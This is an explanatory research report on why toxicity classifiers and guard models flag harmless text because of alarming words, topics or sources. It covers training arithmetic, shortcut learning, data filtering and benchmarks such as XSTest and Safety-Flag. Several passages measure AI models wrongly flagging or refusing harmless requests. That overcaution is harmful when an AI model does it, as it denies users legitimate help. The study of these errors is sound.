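This procedure could create a feedback loop. Suppose the classifier already gives too much weight to the word "gut". Posts containing it get high scores, so more of them reach the annotators. If the annotators lack context and label discussion of films as violence, the new data reinforce the mistake. Threats without violent words get low scores and reach annotators mostly through the random stream, so the classifier has fewer examples of them to learn from.

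But the same procedure could also correct the mistake if the labels are accurate enough. If annotators recognise 90 of every 100 "gut" posts as benign, only 10% of those posts are labelled harmful, compared with about 40% of the whole sample. The word would then count as evidence against harm.

Markov and colleagues did not measure a feedback loop, so its existence is an inference from the design. Their results are evidence against a severe loop, because after three rounds active learning had improved the classifier more than random sampling had in every category. But those results are averages, which could hide a loop confined to a few words.

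The team's check for wrong labels has a similar weakness. They split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. When a model's prediction differed from the label, they treated the text as possibly mislabelled, and they audited a sample of these cases. This can catch isolated errors, but if annotators throughout the data had mistaken the same film slang for threats, both models could learn the mistake and predict the same wrong labels.

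### Classifiers as filters for later models

A classifier can pass its associations on to new language models when developers use it to filter the training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found toxicity classifiers among the filters for Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and the open training dataset Dolma. Many developers disclose little about this step. For example, Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harm in the reports on Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Their survey covers reports up to early 2025, so it may not describe the newest models.

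Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested three toxicity classifiers on sentences naming people. Each removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group, but usually a larger share of the mentions of women than of men. The Dolma classifier, for example, removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women and 0.3% of the mentions of Western men. Some of the difference may reflect the content of the sentences, since the occupation most often removed among Western women, across the word lists and classifiers, was pornographic actor. The developer may want to remove explicit material, but doing so also removes other information about the people concerned.

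In 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues extended the comparison to three guard models, Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. They ran these models and four filters on sentences from the web. Two filters were word lists, including the C4 blocklist, and two were trained classifiers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Of the four filters, the C4 blocklist agreed most with each guard model, with kappas of 0.25 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.50 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

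The overlap does not prove that the guard models had learned the list's words. All of these systems respond to sexual content, so they would agree to some extent even if the guard models classified each sentence correctly. But the list ignores context, so the agreement is a reason to check whether the guard models ignore it too.

The audit also found that the systems flagged mentions of some groups more often than others. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 44% of those mentioning cisgender people. The C4 blocklist flagged 77% and 49%, respectively. The comparison covered only sentences that at least one filter had flagged and did not separate benign sentences from harmful ones, so these percentages are not false positive rates.

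Two linguistics students decided which sentences they would remove from a smaller set of 500. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. Neither percentage applies to web text in general, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. One flagged sentence that the students would have kept praised a drag queen as one of a story's most compelling characters. Like a horror fan's review, it uses a community's vocabulary to describe fiction.

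Neither audit trained a language model on the filtered text to see what changed. Dodge and colleagues had predicted in 2021 that models trained on data like C4 would perform worse on text by and about minorities. Xu and colleagues (2021) supported that concern when they studied detoxification, which aims to make language models produce less toxic text. They found that it damaged models' handling of text mentioning minorities more than their handling of other text.

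Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising harm. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Longpre and colleagues (2024) found that language models performed worse at classifying toxicity when developers had removed toxic text from their training data. A guard model built on a filtered language model may have been trained on too few harmless uses of a word and too few examples of the abuse it is supposed to detect.

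## How training turns a word's frequency into a prediction

A lopsided word count causes harm only when a model uses it to make predictions. The simplest such model classifies a text by whether it contains one particular word, and much of its arithmetic also applies to neural networks.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training texts, of which 2,000 are labelled harmful. Because of skewed sampling and labelling, the word "macabre" appears in 160 texts labelled harmful and 40 labelled benign.

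| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| With "macabre" | 160 | 40 |
| Without "macabre" | 1,840 | 7,960 |
| All texts | 2,000 | 8,000 |

### From counts to a score

The word appears in 8% of the harmful texts and 0.5% of the benign ones. Dividing the first share by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

P("macabre" | harmful) / P("macabre" | benign) = 0.08 / 0.005 = 16

Before anyone reads a text, the odds that it is harmful are 2,000 to 8,000, or 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, finding the word multiplies those odds by 16, which makes them 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 160 of the 200 texts with the word are harmful.

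Classifiers usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds, because evidence from different words can then be added. The starting log-odds are ln 0.25 = −1.39, "macabre" adds ln 16 = 2.77, and the total of 1.39 converts back to a probability of 0.8. A simple word-based classifier stores a number like 2.77 for every word. If "exhibition" were eight times as common in benign texts as in harmful ones, it would subtract ln 8 = 2.08, and a text with both words would score 0.33 (assuming that the words occur independently of each other within each class). Context therefore helps even in this crude model, although "macabre" always adds 2.77 regardless of the words around it.

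Pointwise mutual information, the measure that Wiegand and colleagues used to rank words, compares the 0.8 with the overall share of harmful texts. With logarithms to base 2, it is log₂(0.8 / 0.2) = 2 bits. This describes only the texts that contain the word. Mutual information is the average over all texts, with and without the word:

I(W; Y) = Σ P(*w*, *y*) log₂ [ P(*w*, *y*) / (P(*w*) P(*y*)) ]

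Here, knowing whether a text contains the word removes on average about 0.025 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label. The word strongly influences the verdict on 2% of the texts and has almost no effect on the rest, so a developer who watches only overall accuracy may not notice that the classifier relies on it.

### The same word on another platform

Suppose the developer uses this one-word classifier on a platform where 1% of posts are harmful and "macabre" appears in 2% of harmful posts and 2% of benign posts. Among 100,000 posts, the word appears in 20 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 1,980 of the 99,000 benign ones.

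The classifier gives all 2,000 of these posts a score of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags them all, and 99% of the flags are wrong. It also misses 980 harmful posts. The overall false positive rate is 2%, but among benign posts that contain the word it is 100%.

Part of the error comes from the different share of harmful posts, which the developer can correct for without looking at any words. Starting from odds of 1 to 99 and multiplying by 16 gives a probability of about 14%. That is still far above the true 1%, and the correction leaves every post with "macabre" ranked above every post without it. To correct the factor of 16, the developer would need labelled posts from the new platform or a classifier that uses the rest of the text.

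### Why a network that can use context may not

A transformer can represent the difference between a macabre play and a macabre threat, but it learns to use that difference only if doing so reduces its training loss. This loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it.

Suppose the network starts by giving every text a score of 0.2. Its total loss on the 200 texts containing "macabre" is then about 266. Raising all 200 scores to 0.8 cuts the loss to about 100. This adjustment, tied to a single word, removes more than 60% of the loss, although the network still gives all 200 texts the same score.

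The word's own weight stops changing when the score reaches 0.8. Each text pushes the score towards its label by an amount equal to the remaining error, so the 160 harmful texts push it up by 0.2 each, the 40 benign texts push it down by 0.8 each, and the two totals of 32 cancel out. To reduce the loss further, the network has to learn something that separates the 40 from the 160, such as whether the text has a real target. How much this reduces the loss depends on the number of benign texts. If only 2 of the 200 were benign, the word alone would bring the loss down to about 11, leaving little to gain from context.

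*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models: the loss drops once a model recognises a familiar phrase, even if it has not learned the deeper features of the text. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, summarise earlier work in which the features a model used depended on their predictivity (how reliably they indicate the label in training) and their availability (how easily the model can extract them from the input). A distinctive word is much more available than the relation between a verb, its target and the speaker's intention.

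LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a small network can come to rely on an easier feature instead of the one that determines the label. Each example is a string of plus and minus ones. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry is informative by itself. A third entry, the shortcut, matches the label in nearly all the training examples. The network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples confidently, they produce little further correction, and it barely learns the combination of the first two entries. Its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on those where it fails, even with enough data to learn the combination if there were no shortcut.

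The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the examples get longer. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, the network eventually learned the combination as well, though it never fully dropped the shortcut. With 40 exceptions in 200, "macabre" is closer to the simulations than to the proof.

Chou and Hoang's experiments are another reason to think a model can get past the shortcut. They trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number, which gave the right answer in 90% of the training examples. The smallest models, with one layer, never learned the true rule in 30 runs, but a two-layer version learned it in 23 of 30. When the shortcut was right only half the time, no better than chance, the same two-layer version never learned the rule. Chou and Hoang suggest that a strong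 shortcut lets a model fit the easy examples quickly, so the exceptions drive the rest of training, but they have not tested this by direct intervention.

Their models were trained for up to 15,000 passes through the data, while Markov and colleagues trained OpenAI's moderation model for at most three. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's model also started from a pretrained language model. Still, a moderation model may finish training long before the exceptions have had this effect.

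### What pretraining adds

Most current classifiers begin as language models pretrained on a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune them by continuing the training on labelled examples. Pretraining affects which features are easy to extract. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that they could predict a feature's influence from how extractable it was after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contained for it.

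Pretraining can help a model use context. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on examples that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface pattern equally well. The model could learn from pretraining to prefer the grammatical rule, but only with abundant data.

Two models can react differently to the same skew. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for surface patterns associated with the labels in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They then had a language model rewrite examples to remove each pattern while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa's pretraining used far more text than BERT's, which may explain the difference, but the experiment did not isolate that cause. In a separate test on film reviews,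 they found associations in the data but none that the classifier used.

Fine-tuning does not necessarily erase a model's ability to represent context. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) reports that fine-tuning mainly changes BERT's top few layers and that linguistic features survive. A classifier that flags a review for the word "macabre" may still represent that the sentence is about a play, but give that information too little weight.

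Pretraining could also spread an association to related words. A pretrained model represents words as lists of numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. If fine-tuning raises the score for features that "macabre" shares with "ghoulish", the score for "ghoulish" will rise too, even if that word never appeared in the labelled data.

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, studied how these representations move during fine-tuning. They filtered a collection of online comments so that every training comment containing "people" was toxic, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on it. Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "people" included "women", "person" and "citizens". Afterwards they included "stupidity", "idiots" and "coward". The researchers also used a classifier trained on unfiltered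 data to score the toxicity of the word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. The scores of the old and new neighbours differed by 28.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when they fine-tuned the model without the skew.

The same experiment is evidence that an association doesn't always spread. In a collection of product reviews, Chew and colleagues made "movie" appear only in negative reviews. The corresponding figure for "film" stayed at 0.03 points, even though "film" had been one of the closest neighbours of "movie". A likely reason is that "film" still appeared in reviews with both labels, which kept its learned meaning from shifting. A rare subculture word that is missing from the labelled data would not have that protection, but the experiment did not test such words.

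### Two cases from OpenAI's moderation model

Of the 21 training examples containing "all immigrants", 17 were hateful, which is almost the same skew as in the invented "macabre" example. Markov and colleagues suggest this skew as a possible cause of the model's error. If they are right, 21 examples were enough to create a shortcut in a model trained on tens of thousands of texts.

The wording of the examples may have made the model more likely to learn the shortcut. Some examples disguised the violent word, such as "D3ath" for "death". The team wanted the model to take these spellings into account but found that it handled typos and disguised words badly. If a model does not recognize the disguised word, "all immigrants" is the most available clue left. One of the safe examples warned that threatening to kill all immigrants would lead to jail. To classify it correctly, the model has to distinguish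 a warning about a threat from the threat itself.

The "#" sign is a different kind of clue because it has no plausible connection with hate. The team suspected that the tweet collections were the cause. If so, the sign indicated a text's source, and the source predicted the label. A subculture's abbreviations or punctuation could work the same way.

### Feature strength

When two features predict the label equally well, the training data doesn't determine which one a classifier should use. A set of experiments from 2026 tested which one it learns. In one, researchers fine-tuned a language model to separate Spanish passages of computer code from English prose, then gave it Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted these by language, although it could have separated the training examples equally well by recognising code.

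The researchers repeated this with 37 features, including capital letters, emotional tone, medical subject matter and harmful advice, which gave 663 usable pairs. For each pair, they trained a classifier on two of the four combinations and tested it on the other two, where the features pointed to opposite answers. They then repeated the test with the pairing reversed, making 1,326 tests in all. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Besides fine-tuning, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing the model.

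The measure was the average log-odds, over the two unseen combinations, in favour of the answer that feature A implied rather than feature B. The researchers found that they could assign each feature a single strength *s* so that

*D*(A, B) ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

The system works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. When the researchers predicted each pair's winner from the other pairs' results, they were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Clear wins typically had margins of 5 to 20 units of natural log-odds, a scale on which "macabre" adds 2.77.

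Language and leetspeak (replacing letters with numerals) were among the strongest features. Harmful advice, lying and flattery of the user were among the weakest, which is a concern for safety classifiers because developers might want to detect them. Harmfulness was relatively stronger in a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters. Inserted marks, including single planted words such as "walnut", often influenced fine-tuning far more than their effect on the model's activations would suggest.

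Stating in the prompt which feature to judge usually moved the fine-tuned model towards that feature, but it barely affected the probes. Adding examples that contradicted the stronger feature also helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. The 40 benign texts containing "macabre" might therefore matter more than their 0.4% share of the training set suggests.

These experiments have important limits. A language model wrote most of the passages, and the two features matched perfectly in the main tests, which rarely happens in real moderation data. AI agents wrote much of the code, and nobody reviewed it in detail. According to the write-up, the overall account has about an 80% chance of being correct, but it is more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

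### When a single-word correlation counts as spurious

A weight of 2.77 on "macabre" could be a mistake or a useful piece of evidence. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give the strictest answer: in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means

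P(*y* | *xᵢ*) = 0.5 for every feature *xᵢ*

In film reviews, for example, the word "amazing" usually accompanies praise, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. A competent reader therefore does not judge the review by that word alone.

Gardner and colleagues model biased data collection as a process of rejection. Suppose a word is equally common in two classes, but the collector discards a share *r* of the examples that contain it and have one of the labels. The word's association with the other label then rises from 0.5 to 1 / (2 − *r*). Discarding three quarters of the benign uses raises it to 0.8. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.8 more precise.

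They also propose a test that takes account of how often a word occurs:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p₀*) / √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) / *n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed share of a word's *n* occurrences that carry the label, and *p₀* is the share expected if the word were uninformative. With *p₀* set to the overall 20%, "macabre" has a *z* of about 21. A word found in only five texts, four of them harmful, has the same pointwise mutual information but a *z* of about 3.4, which is below the cutoff of roughly 5 needed to test 28,000 words at once, as the researchers did.

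Even mild correlations affected trained models. Gardner and colleagues gave a classifier single words and compared the 50 most associated with each label to the 50 least associated. The most associated words raised the predicted probability of the label by 8 to 15 percentage points on a large dataset and by 2 points on a much smaller one. These figures may not apply to whole sentences, because a word alone is an unnatural input.

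Schwartz and Stanovsky argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) that removing every such correlation is neither feasible nor desirable. In their example, a tiny training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels, but a model can memorise the four pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would leave the model nothing to learn from. They also argue that readers need default meanings when the context is missing.

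Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, gave training examples different weights to even out thousands of correlations between single words and labels. Models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased, but strong evidence of bias remained, and the reweighting had strengthened associations between labels and two-word phrases. A developer who balanced only the word "macabre" could therefore leave "macabre scene" as a shortcut.

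Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that correlation is the wrong test. He considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a collection where reviewers happen to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Conversely, if half of all sentences contained a negation, "delicious" might have no correlation with the label, even though changing it would still change each sentence's meaning. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a harmful correlation requires knowledge of the task.

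In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) express this idea as two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a word would change the label of a text that has both the word and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text without the label would give the text that label. They call a feature spurious if it is not sufficient, but distinguish irrelevant features, which are also not necessary, from features that matter only in combination with others.

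Under a rule against threats, "#" is irrelevant, so a classifier should give a message the same score with or without it. "Macabre" is also irrelevant under that rule, since removing it would rarely turn a threat into a harmless message. "Gut" is often necessary to a threat but far from sufficient, and "macabre" might play a similar role under a rule against content designed to disturb.

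## How far current moderation models still react to words and topics

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that moderation models still flag harmless text because of alarming words, but the error rate varies widely by model and test. On harmless questions written to contain such words, the best guard models flag fewer than one in twenty, while some general language models flag most of them. Models also seem to react to a text's topic, although the measured effect is small.

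### Harmless questions with alarming words

The usual test for this error is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, that resemble harmful ones. Another 200 prompts are harmful, so a model can't do well by approving everything. The test was meant to check whether chatbots refuse harmless requests, but developers of guard models now use it too.

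*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a guard model called Arbiter. Before it classifies a prompt, Arbiter writes a short argument that the prompt is safe, another that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. On XSTest, it wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts.

For the other systems, Islam and colleagues give only precision and recall, but the error counts can be calculated from those. RLShield and GradSafe are detectors that use general Llama models.

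| System | Safe prompts flagged (of 250) | Harmful prompts missed (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 (3.2%) | 40 (20%) |
| RLShield (Llama-3.1-8B) | 9 (3.6%) | 18 (9%) |
| Arbiter | 12 (4.8%) | 6 (3%) |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 17 (6.8%) | 45 (22.5%) |
| GradSafe (Llama-3.1-8B) | 24 (9.6%) | 13 (6.5%) |
| RLShield (Llama-2-7B) | 29 (11.6%) | 7 (3.5%) |

Arbiter missed the fewest harmful prompts, but two systems had slightly lower false positive rates. The gap between Arbiter and Llama Guard 3 is four prompts, which could be due to chance. Llama Guard 4 made more errors of both kinds than the version it replaced, so a newer model is not necessarily better at this task.

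A low rate on XSTest also doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. The same Arbiter model flagged 38.5% of the safe prompts in AEGIS2.0, another collection of labelled prompts. When Islam and colleagues trained Arbiter on AEGIS2.0 instead, the rate there fell to 13.5%. Much of the gap therefore seems to depend on which dataset's labels the model learned from.

It is unclear whether arguing both sides helped Arbiter handle alarming words, because Islam and colleagues did not test it on XSTest without that step. On other data, a version trained without any reasoning scored slightly lower than Arbiter on one collection (an F1 of 88.0% against 88.9%) and higher on another (71.9% against 68.8%). Arbiter took about ten times as long per prompt as a model that did not reason.

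General language models did much worse. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open models on a sample of 100 safe and 100 harmful XSTest prompts. OLMo-2-7B flagged 9% of the safe prompts, most of the others flagged between 21% and 36%, and Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97%.

The format of the question contributed at least as much to Llama's 97% false positive rate as the alarming words did. Hu had asked each model to answer (A) to flag a text or (B) to leave it alone. Swapping the letters cut Llama's rate to 33% and Gemma-2-9B's from 34% to 14%. Rewording the policy while keeping the original letters cut Llama's rate to 49%. An auditor who tested only the original prompt could have blamed the vocabulary for errors that depended largely on which letter meant "flag".

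### Fewer false alarms but more missed harm

Safety-Flag combines XSTest with six other collections, which include attempts to trick chatbots, conversations, and statements about social groups. Each contributes about 200 texts, roughly half of them harmful. Hu used it to compare the six general models with four guard models, but left out the collection on everyday moral judgements because the guard models were not built for that task.

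| Model | False positive rate | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| General models (mean of six) | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

All four guards had lower false positive rates than the average general model, but Llama-3.1-8B accounts for much of that average. Without it, the general models' mean rate is about 23%.

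The two guards with the lowest false positive rates missed harmful texts most often. ShieldGemma missed some of them because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard and Aegis did better than the general models on both measures, but the training data for each overlapped with one of the test collections.

A model can have a low false positive rate without being good at using context. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of harmless texts across all seven collections, but it missed 54% of harmful ones. For example, it missed a statement, containing no slur, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrongly flagged someone's account of coming out to their parents.

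The four guards date from 2024, and Meta has since released Llama Guard 4. Hu also tested two newer general models from OpenAI. Across all seven collections, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% of harmless texts and missed 25% of harmful ones, while GPT-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% and missed 19%. Those rates are similar to the guards', so the guards' advantage in the main comparison may be partly due to the age and size of the general models used there.

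Human reviewers can correct false positives, but if an operator sends them only the texts a model is least sure about, they won't see its confident mistakes. When Hu set aside the least certain half of each model's decisions, Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17% on all decisions to 8% on the remaining half. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 46% to 33%, still high because the model was very confident about many of the harmless texts it flagged.

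### A guard model that trains on word counts

Some developers deliberately use word frequencies in training. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, describe LEG, a small guard model that classifies a prompt and marks the words that make it unsafe. During training, LEG uses a score for how unevenly each word is split between safe and unsafe contexts:

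δ = |*c*(safe) − *c*(unsafe)| / (*c*(safe) + *c*(unsafe))

If "macabre" appeared 160 times in unsafe contexts and 40 times in safe ones, its score would be (160 − 40) / (160 + 40) = 0.6, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adds a penalty, scaled by this score, only when LEG poorly handles a word used in its more frequent sense. In the researchers' example, the penalty applies to "kill" in a question about killing a person but not in one about killing a computer process.

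This could work against a subculture, whose use of a word is often the less common one in the training data. Examples of that use still count in training but get no extra weight. Islam and Surdeanu report that LEG still performed well on harmless prompts containing unsafe vocabulary. The full procedure, which also includes a similar score for whole prompts, beat a simpler one in 22 of 36 comparisons, so its benefit was modest too.

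The researchers also tested how much LEG relied on individual words by hiding those that its large version had ranked as most clearly unsafe in each prompt. Hiding the top word lowered that version's F1 on AEGIS2.0 from 87.8% to 66.1%, and hiding the top three lowered it to 37.8%. A version trained and tested on another dataset, WildGuardMix, lost only four points when one word was hidden, so the reliance on single words varies with the data.

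These drops do not prove that LEG uses shortcuts, because the hidden word may be necessary to the harm, as "gut" often is in a threat. To find out whether a word has too much influence, a tester has to check how the model responds to harmless uses of it.

### False positives without offensive words

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, asked whether offensive words explain most false positives. They searched three datasets for comments that people had judged harmless, sorted these by whether they contained an insult, slur or swear word, and then asked GPT-4o whether each comment was toxic.

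In the dataset of news-site comments, GPT-4o flagged 49% of the harmless comments that contained an offensive word and 5.6% of those that didn't. Comments without offensive words still made up a large share of the wrongly flagged comments because they were much more common.

Wang and colleagues put that share at roughly half. Their counts give 42% across the three datasets when GPT-4o answered yes or no, ranging from 26% to 70% by dataset. The share was 24% when GPT-4o rated toxicity from 1 to 5 and only ratings of 4 or 5 counted as a flag.

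Single words could still cause these errors. The sorting checked for insults, slurs and profanity, so a word like "gut" or "cadaver" would probably not have counted as offensive. A film review flagged because of "gut" would then be recorded as a false positive with no offensive term.

Wang and colleagues developed a method called Topic Association Analysis to look for causes beyond offensive words. They applied it to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B, all of which now have several successors.

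First, they collected each model's false positives by taking harmless news-site comments with fewer than ten words and no offensive terms, and keeping those the model classified as toxic. This gave them between 1,210 and 5,000 comments per model.

Next, they asked the same model who had most likely written each comment and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo's answer was someone replying to another user in a heated online debate.

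They then used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to identify 17 common topics in these scenarios. They added eight of their own about race, gender and political parties.

Finally, they measured whether each topic was more prominent in the scenario than in the original comment. An embedding model turned the topic, the comment and the scenario into lists of numbers, and the researchers compared their similarity:

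*g* = similarity(topic, scenario) − similarity(topic, comment)

A positive *g* means that the scenario is closer to the topic than the comment was. The topic amplification index is the share of cases with a positive *g* minus the share with a negative one:

*I* = P(*g* > 0) − P(*g* < 0)

If 70% of scenarios moved towards politics and 30% moved away, the index for politics would be 0.4. The index counts only the direction of each shift, so a tiny shift counts as much as a large one.

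Models might bring up politics whenever they have to imagine the source of an online comment. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the same index for harmless comments that the model had classified correctly, and subtracted it from the index for false positives. If the index were 0.4 for false positives and 0.1 for correctly classified comments, the contrast would be 0.3.

The contrast was strongest for debate, conspiracy and politics. It was weak for entertainment, the workplace and healthcare, negative for education, and generally small for race and gender. GPT-4 Turbo produced fewer false positives than the other two models but showed sharper contrasts for debate, conspiracy and politics. Some positive contrast was to be expected because the 17 topics came from the scenarios in the false positives.

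### Whether imagined scenarios reveal the cause

When a model flags "Silence would suit you better" and then describes a hypothetical political argument as the context, the remark's rudeness could explain both, because a rude remark would fit an online argument. The political topic did not necessarily cause the flag.

GPT-4 Turbo also flagged the comment "doubtful any brain damage will be noticeable" as toxic. The scenario it described was a viewer joking about a minor accident on a television show. If the model had based its judgment on that scenario, there would have been little reason to flag the comment.

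The question about scenarios may also have influenced the answers. Its three examples mentioned a politician, a sports show and a workplace meeting, and politics, sport and the workplace were all among the 17 topics. Comparing false positives with correctly classified comments should cancel out some of this influence, since the question used the same examples for both groups.

Wang and colleagues used the scenarios because asking the models directly had produced vague answers, such as that "Can you read?" was probably meant to belittle someone. They do not treat the scenarios as faithful explanations, and they ran a separate experiment to test whether topics affected decisions.

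Researchers put different introductions before each of 5,000 harmless comments, leaving the comments themselves unchanged. The political version began "In a discussion about politics, a politician commented:", and the neutral version referred to "something" and "someone".

| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
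| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |

The introductions changed the false positive rate, so framing can affect a decision. The largest increase was 1.16 percentage points, for GPT-3.5 Turbo when the introduction described the speaker as a Republican. That more than doubled the model's rate, but it affected only about 58 of the 5,000 comments. The workplace introduction lowered Llama's rate.

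The experiment does not isolate the effect of the topic, because the introductions also changed the speaker. The Democrat and Republican versions had the same topic, so the difference between them must come from the speaker's party. Nobody tested an introduction such as "On a forum about slasher films, a fan commented", which could show whether naming the setting makes a horror fan's post more or less likely to be flagged.

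### Judging one criterion at a time

An operator who writes a moderation policy into a general language model's prompt relies on the model to apply it. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this by giving models the same text under three separate criteria.

The appearance criterion is whether sensitive language is explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. The intention criterion is whether the author endorses or encourages harmful behaviour. The demonstration criterion is whether the text provides practical guidance or details that someone could imitate. A question about how to commit a murder might violate the intention criterion but not the demonstration criterion, because it contains no instructions.

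Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as sensitive wording, support for the act described and vivid detail. They then used fixed rules to turn the scores into a label for each criterion. For example, a text violated the appearance criterion if it scored above 2 for sensitive wording.

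They compared these labels with the judgments of five people on 200 texts. The labels matched the majority judgment for 82% of texts on appearance, 84% on intention and 98% on demonstration. Pairs of these people agreed with each other only 70%, 71% and 83% of the time, so the first two criteria are open to considerable disagreement.

The most revealing texts violate one criterion but not the other. A model that ignores which criterion it is given answers the same way both times, so it can never get both answers right. Guessing each answer at random would get both right 25% of the time.

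Among texts whose intention and demonstration labels differed, the four models got both answers right for only 6% to 17% in the dataset of chatbot conversations and 24% to 53% in OpenAI's moderation dataset. Yet the same models were 90% to 94% accurate on the chatbot dataset's original labels, which combine different kinds of harm. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the rule in its prompt.

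When asked to judge a question about which piracy sites to avoid, Llama-3.1-70B flagged it for providing practical guidance, although the question contained none. The word "piracy" is a plausible trigger, but the researchers did not test the question without it.

The models responded to some changes of criterion. In news-site comments, GPT-5.2 got both answers right 74% of the time when the appearance and intention labels differed, but only 46% of the time when they were the same. The appearance criterion produced many more false positives than false negatives, so the model could still fail on a comment that was safe under both criteria because it flagged the wording.

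### Fiction and fan talk

Two of the published false positives for appearance come from ordinary talk about entertainment. In one, somebody joked about people calling "stan culture" (the culture of very devoted fans) toxic, and in the other, a disappointed viewer used a mild swear word about a *Fast & Furious* film. At least one model flagged each post, although the criterion explicitly allows mild or incidental language. These examples are hand-picked, and Zhang and colleagues report no error rate for fans.

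The study's labelling rules could also misclassify horror. A text violates the demonstration criterion if it scores above 3 for harmful themes and above 4 for either step-by-step instructions or vivid detail. A gory scene could meet those conditions without teaching readers anything. A model that correctly did not flag the scene would then be marked as having missed a harmful text. The close agreement with human judges suggests this was rare in the sample, but the sample did not focus on horror.

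In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) inspected the mistakes of their small guard model and found both false positives and false negatives. GLiGuard flagged a question about charging people for a newsletter as non-violent crime, and a question about family gatherings as hate. The researchers attribute many of the false positives to words such as "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". The model also passed a prompt that the dataset labels unsafe, for a cyberpunk novel about a programmer who finds a secret security flaw. People do use fiction to disguise harmful requests, so a guard cannot safely approve everything framed as a story.

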